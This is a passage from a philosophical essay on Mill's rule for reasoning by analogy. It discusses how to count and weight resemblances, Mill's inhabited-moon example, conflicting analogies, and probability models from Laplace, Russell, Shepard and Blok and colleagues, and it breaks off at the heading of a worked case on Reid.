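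Goodman had considered weighting and thought it too unstable to rely on. His example is luggage at an airport check-in desk. A passer-by may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, but the pilot cares mostly about their weight, and the passengers care mostly about who owns them and where they are going. Two bags can therefore be very similar to the pilot and quite different to their owners.

This is less of a problem for Mill, whose list already depends on *m*, than for someone who wants to know how similar two things are in general. If we want to know whether a plane can carry a bag, its weight matters, not its colour. A greater problem is that a property can be natural and still have nothing to do with *m*. To weight the properties for Mill's purpose, we need some idea of how likely each is to be connected with *m*. We turn to analogy because we know little about that, but we usually know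 something. The gardener may not know what makes lavender hardy, but she has better reason to suspect the leaves than the colour of the flowers.

Blumson admits that his approach still has trouble with infinity. A two-kilogram weight is more like a three-kilogram weight than a ten-kilogram one, perhaps because the two lighter ones are both between one and four kilograms. But they are also both between one and 3.5 kilograms, between one and 3.6, and within infinitely many other such ranges. By Blumson's rules, each of these narrower ranges must count at least as much as the wider one, so the total for shared properties is infinite. Anyone using Mill's rule can avoid this by listing mass once, as a quantity, and noting the difference between the two values.

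In *Similarity After Goodman* (2011), Decock and Douven argue that Goodman's insights, though valuable, don't justify dismissing overall similarity as senseless, as some writers have done. They base this on later work in psychology and cognitive science, and draw on Peter Gärdenfors's geometric theory of similarity, among others. But Blumson reports that Gärdenfors himself saw no way to define similarity as the number of shared properties. So similarity may well be defensible against Goodman without giving Mill the plain count that his "nine out of ten" requires.

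### Letting facts about the subject decide

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton (2021) doubts that anyone will ever find a general formula for weighing resemblances. In a 2011 draft of his chapter on analogy, he called the search for a formal theory "an insoluble problem". On his view, any justified argument from analogy rests on a particular fact about the two cases, and this fact differs from one argument to the next. Philosophers keep adding conditions to their formulas to cover more cases, but they still have to rely on their own judgement at crucial moments.

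Norton's best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of a waxing moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of the bright part. The points grew and eventually joined the bright part, much as sunrise on earth lights mountain peaks before the plains. He concluded that the moon has mountains too, and used geometry to estimate that the highest was about four miles tall.

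Norton says that the resemblance between the earth and the moon contributes little to this argument, even though it looks like an argument from one to the other. Galileo needed the fact that the dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The mountains and their height follow from that. He could have compared the moon to someone turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose catches the light first. A head has far less in common with the moon than the earth has, but it would have supported the conclusion equally well.

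Engineers do something similar with the Reynolds analogy, which compares how a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum with how it loses heat. They want to know how good the analogy is because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Norton notes that they measure whether one eighth of a number for friction equals a number for heat transfer, rather than counting agreements and differences. The two are roughly equal for gases in turbulent flow, but not for liquids or for smooth flow.

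Norton is right that a relevant fact, once we have it, is better evidence than any count of resemblances, and Mill would largely agree. But Norton's account is less helpful to someone who doesn't have the fact yet. Galileo first had to infer that the patches were shadows, and he did so because they moved just as shadows do. Norton accepts that this step was inductive and assumed that nothing else could produce the same pattern. This one telling resemblance supported the conclusion, and Galileo didn't need to count any others.

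When someone doubts an analogy, Norton advises investigating the facts further. A pharmacologist can do that, but may have to decide today which of several compounds to test first. Norton could reply that even this decision depends on facts, such as how often compounds of similar structure have similar effects. If so, the pharmacologist can still list the compounds' properties, provided that what is known about drugs determines which ones to include.

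### Would ultimate properties settle the count?

Mill may seem to have already solved this problem with his ultimate properties, which don't result from any others. If we counted only these, we would never count a cause and its effects separately. The moon's lack of clouds would drop off the list, and so would a plant's being "narrow-leaved or a teapot", because the plant fits that description only as a result of having narrow leaves.

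But Mill's own account of which properties are ultimate leaves hardly anything to count. Two chapters after the one on analogy, he says that only the chemical elements have any properties we can be certain are ultimate. The properties of compounds presumably result from those of their elements. For living things, he sees reason to believe that "none of their properties are ultimate", so a gardener who followed him strictly couldn't count any property she could see in a plant. Elsewhere he goes further and says we aren't sure that any law yet discovered is ultimate.

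Even an element's properties may not be ultimate. Mill's examples of fixed properties in elements include the yellow of sulphur and the malleability of gold, and physicists have since explained both by the behaviour of electrons. Such explanations shorten the list of ultimate properties, but Mill expected the known list to grow, because he thought scientists would usually discover new properties in a compound's elements each time they explained the compound.

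Suppose physicists did one day complete the list. Lavender, hostas and writing desks all consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, so they would share the basic properties of their parts but differ in how those parts are arranged. We can describe an arrangement in as much or as little detail as we like, and split or merge its features, so we would face the same counting problem again.

Still, Mill's distinction is useful if we apply it only as far as our knowledge goes. It is enough for the baker to know that the university accounts for the cyclists and the flats, and to know of nothing further back that accounts for both the university and the low wages. She doesn't need to trace the university back to anything ultimate.

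### Drawing up the list

A careful user of Mill's rule should therefore group entries that have a known common cause. The baker can note what each entry results from and, if that cause is already on the list, put the entry under it. Anything she has only inferred goes under the observation she inferred it from, as the moon's water goes under its clouds. If she only suspects a common cause, she can keep the entries separate but mark them as possibly one. She has to group the differences in the same way as the agreements.

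She should also fix the list before she sees the total. If she badly wants a second shop, she will find it easy to count the university as five agreements, and the low wages and missing station as one difference. She can guard against this by choosing the headings from the source case alone. Before visiting the second town, she could list what her present shop's success might depend on: who buys her bread, what they can afford, who else sells it and how customers get there. When she compares the towns under these four headings, they agree on the first and differ on the other three. She can add anything important she notices later, as long as she says she added it afterwards.

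Finally, she should report how the result changes under another reasonable grouping. The low wages and the lack of a station might both be due to the second town's remoteness, which would leave one agreement and two differences instead of three. The differences would still outnumber the agreements. Only the ungrouped list, with five agreements and three differences, favours the new shop, because it counts the students several times. If she had found two equally well-supported groupings with opposite results, she would have had to report that she could not settle the matter by counting.

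## Weighing agreements against differences

After drawing up a fair list, the baker still has to decide what it shows about her new shop. Mill described this step as a "competition" between the known agreements and the known differences. The analogy makes it likely or unlikely that B has *m*, depending on which side outweighs the other.

Mill held that a difference is evidence against *m*, a "counter-probability of the same nature on the other side". This goes further than the common view that differences weaken an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's warning in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) that with every departure from similarity "you diminish proportionably the evidence". On that view, enough differences would leave us with no evidence for *m*.

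The gardener's four candidates for what makes her lavender hardy show why Mill was right to weigh differences against agreements. Finding narrow leaves on the shrub raises the chance that it has the responsible property from 1/2 to 5/8. Finding broad leaves instead lowers the chance from 1/2 to 3/8. If she finds narrow leaves and soft stems, the two findings cancel out and the chance stays at 1/2.

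The agreement and the difference cancel out only because she thought each property had an even chance of being present. If she knows instead that nine in ten of the nursery's shrubs have woody stems, finding woody stems adds only 2.5 percentage points to the chance, while finding soft stems subtracts 22.5. So a difference can be nine times as strong as an agreement, even when both are the same kind of evidence.

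Mill himself argued more generally that things with different ultimate properties will differ at least as much in the properties that result from them, and that the unknown differences will, on average, bear some proportion to the known ones. Each known difference is therefore a sign of others, and *m* may be among them. He called the first claim "certain", which is too strong, because atoms of carbon-12 and carbon-13 have different numbers of neutrons yet behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The argument is reasonable as a claim about averages, but we can't infer from an average whether a particular difference matters to a particular *m*.

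### Mill's two verdicts on the moon

Mill's main example is the question whether the moon has inhabitants, as the earth does. He assumed that having inhabitants is a derivative property. These are the agreements and differences he listed:

| Agreements with the earth | Differences from the earth |
|---|---|
| Solid | Smaller |
| Opaque | More uneven surface |
| Nearly spherical | Apparently volcanic all over |
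| Seems to have, or to have had, active volcanoes | No atmosphere dense enough to bend light |
| Gets about as much heat and light from the sun | No clouds |
| Turns on its axis | No water (inferred) |
| Made of matter that gravitates, with all that results from this | |

Nobody had seen the far side of the moon, so Mill claimed the last three differences only for the side facing the earth. Volcanoes appear in both columns because the moon resembles the earth in having them but differs in having them everywhere. Astronomers have since found that impacts made nearly all the moon's craters and that some craters near the poles contain ice.

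Mill thought nobody would deny that the agreements in the left-hand column, if they were all we knew, made inhabitants more likely, though he considered it useless to estimate by how much. He reached two conclusions after adding the differences in the right-hand column. The first was that the differences, taken "merely as such", might balance the agreements, and the analogy would then give no reason to expect inhabitants or to rule them out.

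His other verdict depends on what the differences are. Animals on earth cannot live without air and water. If there are animals on the moon, something quite different must keep them alive, and Mill inferred that they must owe their existence to the moon's differences from the earth, not to the agreements. He concluded that all the agreements then count against lunar life. The more the moon resembles the earth in other respects, the less reason we have to think it inhabited. (He was kinder to the planets that have air and clouds.)

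To reach this verdict, Mill had to use knowledge of what animals on earth depend on, which isn't in either column. Long experience has established that they need air and water, so he was using a complete induction about the source case to weigh the items in an analogy. He also saw that this induction doesn't cover the moon, where life might have other causes.

### Do the remaining agreements count against life?

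Mill claimed that the remaining agreements stop being evidence for lunar life, and that they become evidence against it. The first claim is reasonable, because sunlight and solid ground support animals on earth only in combination with air and water, so they are no reason to expect animals where air and water are missing. The second claim needs a further assumption, which a simple model makes explicit.

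The table covers a large number of imaginary bodies without air or water, half of them otherwise like the earth and half otherwise unlike it. It gives three invented sets of rates at which life arises on them, as the number per 10,000 with life. The last two columns give the chance of life on one such body, before and after we learn that it is otherwise like the earth.

| Rate on bodies otherwise like the earth | Rate on bodies otherwise unlike the earth | Chance before we know which kind it is | Chance once we know it is like the earth |
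|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

With the rates in the top row, learning of the resemblance cuts the chance of life by more than four-fifths. With equal rates it makes no difference, and with the rates in the bottom row it nearly doubles the chance. Air and water could be indispensable to life on earth in all three cases. Mill therefore has to assume that life without air and water arises less often on bodies that otherwise resemble the earth than on bodies that don't.

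Mill could defend this assumption by saying that whatever replaces air and water on the moon must be something the earth lacks, so each further agreement between the earth and the moon leaves fewer things that could be the replacement. But the replacement might work only in combination with things that the two share.

Suppose someone finds a car with no fuel tank and wonders whether it can be driven. If it can, it is probably electric. An exhaust pipe would make the car more like ordinary cars but less likely to be drivable, because electric cars don't have one. The car is more likely to be an ordinary one whose tank somebody has removed. Four sound tyres would also make it more like ordinary cars, but they would make it more likely to be drivable, because electric cars need tyres too and wrecks often lack them. In general, a resemblance counts against the property *m* if it is less common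 among things that have *m* in a different way from the usual one than among things that lack *m*.

Sunlight may be like the tyres, since any kind of life would presumably need a source of energy. The moon's volcanoes may or may not be like the exhaust pipe. Mill had no examples of life without air and water, so he couldn't know which features accompany such life. He was entitled to say that the remaining agreements no longer support lunar life, but he had no evidence that they count against it.

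### Why the totals cannot simply be subtracted

Whether the remaining agreements count for or against life, the lack of air and water matters far more. If one in ten bodies with air and water had life, and one in 1,000 without them did, their absence would make life a hundred times less likely. Each resemblance in the table changes the chance by less than a factor of six.

A single difference can outweigh any number of agreements. If a baker uses her usual flour, water, salt, bowl, oven and timings but forgets the yeast, the loaf won't rise. Someone who subtracted one difference from six agreements would still expect it to rise. Using the same brand of salt would add another agreement without making the loaf any more likely to rise.

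One agreement can also outweigh several differences. If the gardener is 70% sure that lavender owes its hardiness to its narrow leaves, and gives each of the other three properties a 10% chance of being the cause, then a shrub with narrow leaves and none of the other three has a 70% chance of sharing the property that makes lavender hardy.

A missing condition is decisive only if nothing in the target case can have the same effect. Dough without yeast, for example, can still rise if the baker used baking soda. So for each important difference, we need to ask whether *m* depends on that feature in the source case and whether anything in the target case could replace it.

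Mary Hesse turned this idea into a requirement. She held that an analogy is unacceptable once the target is known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. Fluid is conserved as it flows, so on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

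The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a property may be essential to one argument and irrelevant to another. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and we might infer by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The conclusion is true, even though rectangles and boxes differ in ways that seem essential, such as their number of dimensions.

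The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test in 2010 that deals with this example. We first state exactly how the agreements are connected with *m* in the source case, and then check whether the target is known to lack anything the connection relies on. One proof about rectangles relies on the fact that when two positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. Here the numbers are the lengths of the two sides, *a* and *b*, whose product is the area. A box with edges *a*, *b* and *c* has three different faces, with areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of these three numbers, and their product is the square of the volume:

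*ab* × *bc* × *ca* = (*abc*)²

The rule about sums and products also holds for three numbers, so the volume is largest when the three faces are equal in area, which makes the box a cube. Everything used in the proof about rectangles has a counterpart in the box.

The analogy between the earth and the moon fails Bartha's test, because the connection between the earth's other features and its animals relies on air and water, which the moon lacks. But failing the test means only that the analogy doesn't support the conclusion. This fits Mill's claim that the agreements stop helping, but it doesn't support his claim that they count against lunar life.

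### Sharing a feature that prevents *m*

The encyclopedia also considers a rule inspired by Mill, on which support for the conclusion rises with the number of agreements and falls with the number of differences. It rejects the rule, partly because some similarities don't make the conclusion more likely and some differences don't make it less likely. The rule is close to Mill's general remarks about resemblances and differences, but his treatment of the moon doesn't follow it.

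The clearest exceptions are features that tend to prevent *m*. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, describe experiments that Lee and Holyoak published in 2008. The source case had two causes that promote an effect and one that tends to prevent it, and the effect occurred. One target case shared all three causes, and another only the two that promote the effect. People rated the target without the preventive cause as less similar to the source, but more likely to show the effect. Earlier computer models of analogy predicted the opposite, because in those models a closer match always made the inference stronger.

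Simple arithmetic supports people's ratings, though the ratings themselves don't prove that people reasoned well. Suppose each promoting cause, acting alone, produces the effect half the time, and the two act independently. Both fail a quarter of the time, so together they produce the effect 75% of the time. If the preventive cause blocks it in 40% of those cases, the figure falls to 45%. Holyoak and colleagues' model combines causes in this way. Since a person who has seen one source case can't know how strong each cause is, the model averages over the possible strengths, giving more weight to those that fit what happened in the source.

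This is consistent with Mill's claim that B would certainly have *m* if it matched A in every ultimate property. A has *m* in spite of the preventive cause, and so would a perfect copy of A. But when the match is incomplete, the promoting causes may be weaker in B, so a cause that did not prevent *m* in A may prevent it in B.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher McKay argued in 1993 that simple life might exist on Mars, by analogy with the microbes that live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Freezing temperatures make life harder in both places. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today but more suitable for life.

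Mill discussed how causes can counteract one another in the chapter before the one on analogy. But he screens out only properties known to have nothing to do with *m*, so causes that tend to prevent *m* stay on the list. If both cases have such a cause, we shouldn't count it as an agreement in favour of *m*. If only the source has one, its absence from the target is a difference that makes *m* more likely.

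### Conflicting analogies

The discussion so far has involved only one source case. Mill added that a new case may resemble some cases that have *m* and others that are known to lack it. Amber shares some properties with plant products and others with minerals. An unattributed painting may look like one master's work in some ways and another's in other ways. A vase may resemble Greek, Etruscan and Egyptian pottery.

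A conflicting analogy is more informative than an ordinary difference. If the gardener's new shrub has broad leaves, it differs from lavender. If she also knows that broad-leaved hydrangeas wilt in her dry bed, she has a case in which broad leaves went with failure. Hydrangeas also have woody stems, as lavender does, so woody stems can't be enough to make a plant hardy there, though they might still be necessary.

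Mill assumed that the new case has no feature already proved to be a conclusive mark of either kind. An insect trapped in amber would be such a mark, because it shows that the amber was once soft and sticky, as resin is. By contrast, the fact that people dig amber out of the ground is weak evidence that it is a mineral, because they also dig up coal, which comes from plants.

Mill didn't explain how to settle a conflict when there is no conclusive mark. His three-part rule compares a target with one source at a time. Applying it to each source and choosing the one with the better result would give too much weight to features the sources share. Etruscan potters often imitated Greek vases, so a vase that looks Greek may well be Etruscan. The weight given to a feature should depend on how much more common it is in one group than in the other.

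Suppose a picture is by one of two painters, and we start with no reason to favour either. It has loose brushwork, a dark background and a low horizon, each of which is twice as common in the first painter's work as in the second's. If these features occur independently in each painter's work, together they make the odds eight to one in favour of the first painter. But the hands are drawn in a way found in half of the second painter's pictures and only one in a hundred of the first's. This favours the second painter by 50 to one, so the overall odds are about six to one for the second painter, even though the picture resembles the first painter's work in three ways and the second's in only one.

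Judges regularly face conflicting analogies. The encyclopedia describes a British case of 1932 in which the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. In another case that year, a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the same principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. In 1941 a court considered whether an engineering firm was liable for a negligent repair that made a lift collapse. A lift has far more in common with a crane than with a bottle of ginger beer, but the court extended the ginger-beer principle to it. Like the drinker, who could not inspect the product beforehand, someone stepping into a lift cannot inspect the repair.

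That one feature could decide the matter because earlier judges had made it part of the legal test, but nobody can make a feature of amber decisive by ruling that it is. When such a conflict concerns a matter of fact and the evidence is evenly balanced, Mill's account provides no way to break the tie. An art historian in that position would do better to look for a conclusive mark, such as a pigment first made after one of the painters had died.

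## Allowing for what is unknown and giving a probability

Weighing agreements against differences leaves out the properties nobody has examined. Mill thought some planets were enough like the earth for the analogy to favour the view that they were inhabited. But astronomers knew so few of the planets' properties, compared with the number they didn't know, that he gave the resemblance "but trifling weight".

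Logicians still accept that the less we know about the things compared, the weaker the argument. *Demonstrative and non-demonstrative reasoning by analogy* (Ippoliti, 2008) includes this principle in a list of seven common criteria. But "weaker" can mean two different things.

### Two meanings of "trifling weight"

Suppose half the shrubs in a nursery can survive in dry soil. The gardener finds one whose leaves match her lavender's, but she has checked nothing else. On one reading of Mill, her ignorance keeps the probability close to its starting value. The leaves might raise it from 50% to 55%, whereas a full examination with equally good results would have raised it to 90%. On the other reading, the probability is 90% in both cases, but it is less secure when she has checked only the leaves, because examining the roots could change it greatly. Keynes treated this security as a separate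 quantity, which he called the weight of an argument.

Mill's wording gives some support to each reading. He said that the analogy with the planets gives "a decided preponderance" in favour of their resembling the earth, and then that it deserves little weight. This suggests a high figure that we shouldn't rely on. But he later called the results of such speculations "slight probabilities", which suggests a low figure. A low figure also fits better with his later view that a probability is the degree of ground we have for expecting something, since someone who has checked only the leaves has little ground for expecting anything.

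On the first reading, ignorance doesn't always make the conclusion unlikely. If nine in ten of the nursery's shrubs survive in dry soil, the gardener should expect this one to survive even if she knows nothing else about it. She should reduce the effect of the resemblance, not the probability itself. The counting rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects does allow for this distinction. As *A Short Remark on Analogical Reasoning* (2019) quotes it, the rule assigns the conclusion a "degree of support" instead of a probability, because evidence from outside the analogy may also affect its probability.

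### Where nine to one could come from

Mill gives odds of nine to one, a probability of 0.9, when we have observed B a great deal and found that it agrees with A in nine out of ten of its known properties. Mill didn't derive the figure, but we can work out what would make it correct.

Suppose *m* depends on exactly one of the ten properties and each is equally likely to be it. B lacks only one of the ten, so the chance that B has the one *m* depends on is 0.9, as Mill said.

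But *m* may depend on several properties together, as a plant's hardiness might depend on its roots, leaves and sap. If *m* depends on *r* of the ten, and every set of *r* properties is equally likely to be the right one, B has everything needed only if the property it lacks is not in the set. The chance of that is

(10 − *r*)/10

This gives 0.9 when *r* is 1, 0.7 when *r* is 3 and 0.5 when *r* is 5. If *m* depends on all ten properties, the chance is zero, even though B agrees with A in nine of them.

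Ippoliti gives the general formula. If two things agree in *s* of *n* properties, and *r* of the *n* are relevant, the chance that they agree in all the relevant ones is C(*s*, *r*)/C(*n*, *r*), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways of choosing *r* items from *n*. The table gives the results for ten properties.

| Agreements out of ten | One relevant property | Three relevant properties | Five relevant properties |
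|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The probability equals the share of agreements only in the first column. If three properties are relevant, a plant that matches lavender in half of its properties has a one in twelve chance of matching it in all three.

These are the chances that B has *m* for the same reason as A, but B may have *m* from another cause. If three properties make lavender hardy, and one in five plants that lack one or more of them is hardy for some other reason, the chance with nine agreements rises from 0.70 to 0.76. The added 0.06 is a fifth of the remaining 0.30. But B may contain something that prevents *m*, such as a disease that kills the shrub despite its excellent roots.

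The calculation also assumes that every set of properties is equally likely to be the one that matters, though we often know that some are more likely than others. Mill offered his odds for "any given derivative property" of A, as if they applied equally to every *m*, but Davies used his robins example to show that the same resemblance can support one conclusion and not another.

Ippoliti himself doubts that any number of similarities can justify an analogy, because a single relevant difference can spoil it. That shows only that the conclusion is uncertain, and Mill claimed only a probability for it. A better reason for doubt is that Ippoliti's formula depends on assuming equal likelihood, which similarity alone can't justify.

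### Adding the properties nobody has examined

So far, the property responsible for *m* has been one of the ten on the list. Suppose now that the plants have 100 properties, that hardiness depends on exactly one of them, and that the gardener has examined only ten. Nine of these agree. There is a one in ten chance that the responsible property is among those she has examined, and if so the chance that the shrub shares it is 0.9. Otherwise it is among the other 90, and the chance that the shrub shares it is the rate of agreement among those, which we can call *q*. Altogether the chance is

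0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *q* = 0.09 + 0.9*q*

If *q* is 0.9, this comes to 0.90, and Mill's odds are right again. If *q* is 0.5, it comes to 0.54. The gardener would have said 0.50 before examining anything, so nine agreements out of ten have added four percentage points. Even ten out of ten would have added only five. These figures illustrate the first reading of "trifling weight", in which the known resemblances matter little because the responsible property is probably not among those examined.

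The chance is lower if hardiness depends on several properties. If three of the 100 properties are relevant and each unexamined property has an even chance of agreeing, the nine agreements raise the chance from 0.125 to about 0.16. If the unexamined properties agree nine times in ten, the chance is about 0.73, still well below Mill's figure.

So a great deal depends on whether the examined properties are evidence about *q*. Mill thought they were, since he expected unknown differences to be in proportion to known ones, for instance between a newly discovered animal and a familiar one that it closely resembles. In effect, he treated the known properties as a sample of all the properties. This gives a second way to reach odds of nine to one, without knowing how many properties *m* depends on. We treat *m* as one more property drawn from the same stock, nine-tenths of which agree.

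This second route requires care about whose properties we count. "Nine out of ten of its known properties" most naturally means nine-tenths of B's. Suppose A is a motorcycle and B is a bicycle. The motorcycle has nearly all the parts that the bicycle has, such as wheels, brakes, handlebars and a saddle, but it also has an engine, a fuel tank, an exhaust and many other parts that the bicycle lacks. If we want to know whether the bicycle has some part that the motorcycle has, we need the share of the motorcycle's parts that the bicycle also has, which is much lower.

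Amos Tversky's measure of similarity, which Ippoliti describes, allows for this by giving separate weights to features only A has and features only B has. Another remedy is to list questions instead of parts, so that "Does it have an engine?" counts as a disagreement whichever vehicle we start from.

### The number examined and the share examined

If the known properties were a random sample, Mill would have been wrong to worry about how small a share of the whole they make up, because the accuracy of a random sample from a large population depends mostly on how many items are in the sample. Suppose a merchant tests 100 seeds taken at random from a sack of a million, and 90 sprout. The standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, is 3 percentage points. If the sack held only 1,000 seeds, he would have tested a tenth of them instead of one in 10,000, but the standard error would still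 be 2.8 points. If he tests ten seeds from a packet of 100 and nine sprout, he has again tested a tenth of the seeds, but the standard error is about 9 points.

The same is true of Mill's odds. Agreement in nine properties out of ten and agreement in 90 out of 100 are the same share, but the second is better evidence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that takes account of the difference. If we begin by treating every possible rate of agreement from zero to 100% as equally likely, and then find *k* agreements in *n* randomly chosen properties, the chance that the next one agrees is

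(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Nine out of ten gives 10/12, or 0.83, odds of five to one. Ninety out of 100 gives 91/102, or 0.89, odds of roughly eight to one. As the sample grows, the figure approaches Mill's nine to one without reaching it. Mill did say "after much observation of B", and with a long enough list his figure would be close enough.

Laplace's rule also shows that the two readings of "trifling weight" can both be true. Before any observations, the rule gives 1/2. Ten observations leave the figure closer to 1/2 than 100 do, as the first reading implies. They also leave it easier for later observations to change. Suppose the gardener examines ten more properties and only five agree. If she started with nine out of ten, her figure falls from 0.83 to 0.68. If she started with 90 out of 100, it falls only from 0.89 to 0.86.

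The starting probability is a choice. Someone who expected little agreement between the plants might start at 0.2 and hold that opinion as firmly as if two of ten earlier observations had been agreements. Nine agreements out of ten would then raise the probability only to 0.55, while 90 out of 100 would raise it to 0.84. Two people who start with very different probabilities can therefore still disagree widely after a short list of observations but end up close together after a long one.

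But the known properties of a plant or a planet are not a random sample. People learn first about what is easy to observe. In the shop, the gardener can see the shrub's leaves and stems but not its roots. She also picked this shrub for comparison because it looked like lavender, so the visible agreements partly result from her choice, and the hidden properties may agree much less often. Many visible properties also share a cause, so they aren't independent draws.

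Mill was therefore right to worry about unknown properties, but the ratio of known to unknown properties is a poor measure of the risk. Nobody can count properties that nobody has noticed, and the ratio treats all unexamined properties as equally relevant. The gardener would do better to ask which kinds of property she hasn't examined and whether hardiness could depend on them. Examining 20 more features of the leaves would reduce the unknown share, but if hardiness may well depend on the roots, she would learn more by tipping the shrub out of its pot to look at them.

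### When nobody knows how many properties matter

The gardener probably doesn't know how many properties make lavender hardy, so she can't tell which column of the table to use. In 1986 Stuart Russell, who worked with Davies on determination rules, analysed this situation by calculating the probability that a source case will give a correct conclusion about the target. He assumed only that some relevant features appear somewhere in the descriptions of the two cases.

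We can see how such a calculation might work with a small example, which is not Russell's own. Suppose the gardener is sure that hardiness depends on at least one of ten properties, and treats every number from one to ten as equally likely. For each number, she also treats every possible set of properties as equally likely. She can then work out the chance for each number and take the average:

| Agreements out of ten | Chance of agreeing in everything relevant |
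|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

A single difference more than halves the chance, and each further difference takes away less than the one before. With nine agreements out of ten, the shrub is now slightly more likely than not to lack something that hardiness depends on. If the gardener had good reason to think that hardiness depends on no more than three of the ten, with one, two and three equally likely, nine agreements would give a probability of 0.80 that the shrub has everything it needs to be hardy. Mill's odds therefore depend heavily on how many conditions *m* has, which people who argue from analogy rarely state.

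Russell found that his predicted curve closely matched data that the psychologist Roger Shepard had collected on people and animals in many kinds of task. Shepard studied generalisation, the tendency to respond to one thing as one has learned to respond to another. For example, a person who has learned a different response to each of several shades of blue will sometimes give one shade's response to another. In *Stimulus and Response Generalization*, Shepard modelled the probability of confusing two stimuli as decaying exponentially with the psychological distance between them, so each equal step in distance reduces the probability by the same proportion.

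Counting differences can produce nearly the same curve. If ten properties out of 100 are relevant, each of the first few differences removes about a tenth of the remaining chance. Five differences leave a chance of 0.58, ten leave 0.33 and 20 leave 0.10. But if only one of the 100 is relevant, the chance falls in a straight line, by one percentage point for each difference. Whether the curve matches Shepard's data therefore depends partly on how many properties we assume are relevant.

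The match is evidence about how people and animals generalise, but it doesn't show how often they are right. The two may be connected, since an animal that generalised badly about which berries are poisonous wouldn't live long. But that gives us little reason to trust the same habit on questions that no animal's survival has depended on, such as whether a planet has inhabitants.

In 1987 Shepard proposed his own explanation, based on assumptions about natural kinds. Suppose a bird finds that a berry of a certain size is bitter. Berries within some range of sizes will be bitter too, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where in it this berry falls. A berry of nearly the same size is within most of the possible ranges, while a much larger one is only within the widest. If ranges of 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres are equally likely, and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere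 within its range, the chance that a second berry is bitter is 0.48 if it is 1 millimetre larger, 0.21 if it is 2 millimetres larger and 0.06 if it is 3 millimetres larger. This gives another steep curve that flattens out, but without counting properties. It assumes instead that things with the same effect lie close together on the scale we are using.

However, Nosofsky (1988) reported that when people identified and categorised stimuli in his experiments, similarity followed a bell-shaped Gaussian curve instead of Shepard's exponential one. On a Gaussian curve, the first small differences have hardly any effect and later ones have much more, whereas in the table above the first difference has the largest effect. So the agreement between Russell's analysis and Shepard's data doesn't establish a general law of how similarity affects judgement.

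Russell concluded that the usefulness of similarity seems to rest on basic assumptions about how we represent things. His analysis requires the descriptions to include the relevant features. For example, a gardener who described plants only by their price, label and pot could find that two plants matched on all ten features compared, but would learn nothing about how they cope with drought.

### Starting from how likely *m* was anyway

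An analogy also has to be combined with whatever we knew about B beforehand. Blok, Medin and Osherson (2002), in *Probability from similarity*, proposed a formula for doing this. It uses three numbers: how similar A and B are, on a scale from zero to one; how likely B was to have *m* before we learned anything about A; and how likely A was to have *m* before we found out that it does. If *s* is the similarity, the new probability that B has *m* is

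P(B has *m*)^α, where α = ((1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*))^(1 − P(A has *m*))

When the similarity is zero, α is 1 and the probability does not change. As the similarity approaches one, α approaches zero and the probability approaches certainty. This is how resemblance should work on the first reading of "trifling weight", if an analogy based on very few known properties counts as having little similarity. If A and B each had an even chance of having *m* initially, a similarity of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.85, not 0.9.

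The formula also accounts for how surprising it was to find *m* in A, which Mill's rule leaves out. Blok and colleagues give the example of learning that newborn elephants weigh at least an ounce. Everyone already knew that, so it is no evidence about the weight of newborn rats. Suppose the similarity between A and B is 0.5 and B starts with a 50% chance of having *m*. If A also had a 50% chance, finding *m* in A raises B's chance to 67%. If A was already 90% likely to have *m*, B's chance rises only to 54%.

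The formula can give impossible results, however. Suppose the similarity is 0.9, A has an even chance of having *m*, and B has a chance of only 0.1. The formula then gives B a chance of 0.59 once we know that A has *m*. But A has *m* half the time, so A and B would both have it about 30% of the time, even though B has it only 10% of the time. Blok and colleagues knew that estimates from similarity can conflict with a person's other probabilities, and they proposed adjusting all the figures afterwards to make them consistent. Someone who wants a single figure therefore has to check it against the starting probabilities, which in this example limit the chance to at most 0.2.

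To test the formula, they asked 18 students at Northwestern University to rate how similar five American universities were to one another, including Harvard, Yale and Oklahoma State. The students also estimated how likely it was that over 60% of each university's graduates would earn more than $50,000 a year in their first job, and then how likely this was for one university if it was true of another. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the students' average estimates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers compared the formula with what students believed, not with what graduates earned, so the result shows that the formula describes people's reasoning well in this case, but not that the reasoning was accurate.

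They also extended the formula to two source cases, where the correlation was 0.92. A second source normally strengthens the conclusion, but it adds little if it closely resembles the first. If we know that porpoises can hear ultrasound, learning that dolphins can hear it too hardly changes the chance that otters can. Mill's nine-to-one odds can't reflect this, because they come from comparing B with a single A.

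Even with these refinements, the user has to judge similarity with *m* in mind and check that A's having *m* doesn't make B less likely to have it, as one runner's gold medal makes another's less likely. In an example from Blok and colleagues, a rise in Dell's share of the computer market makes a rise in HP's less likely. The more alike the two companies are, the more customers Dell is likely to have taken from HP, so greater similarity can make a rise in HP's share even less likely.

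## A worked case: Reid's argument that other planets are inhabited

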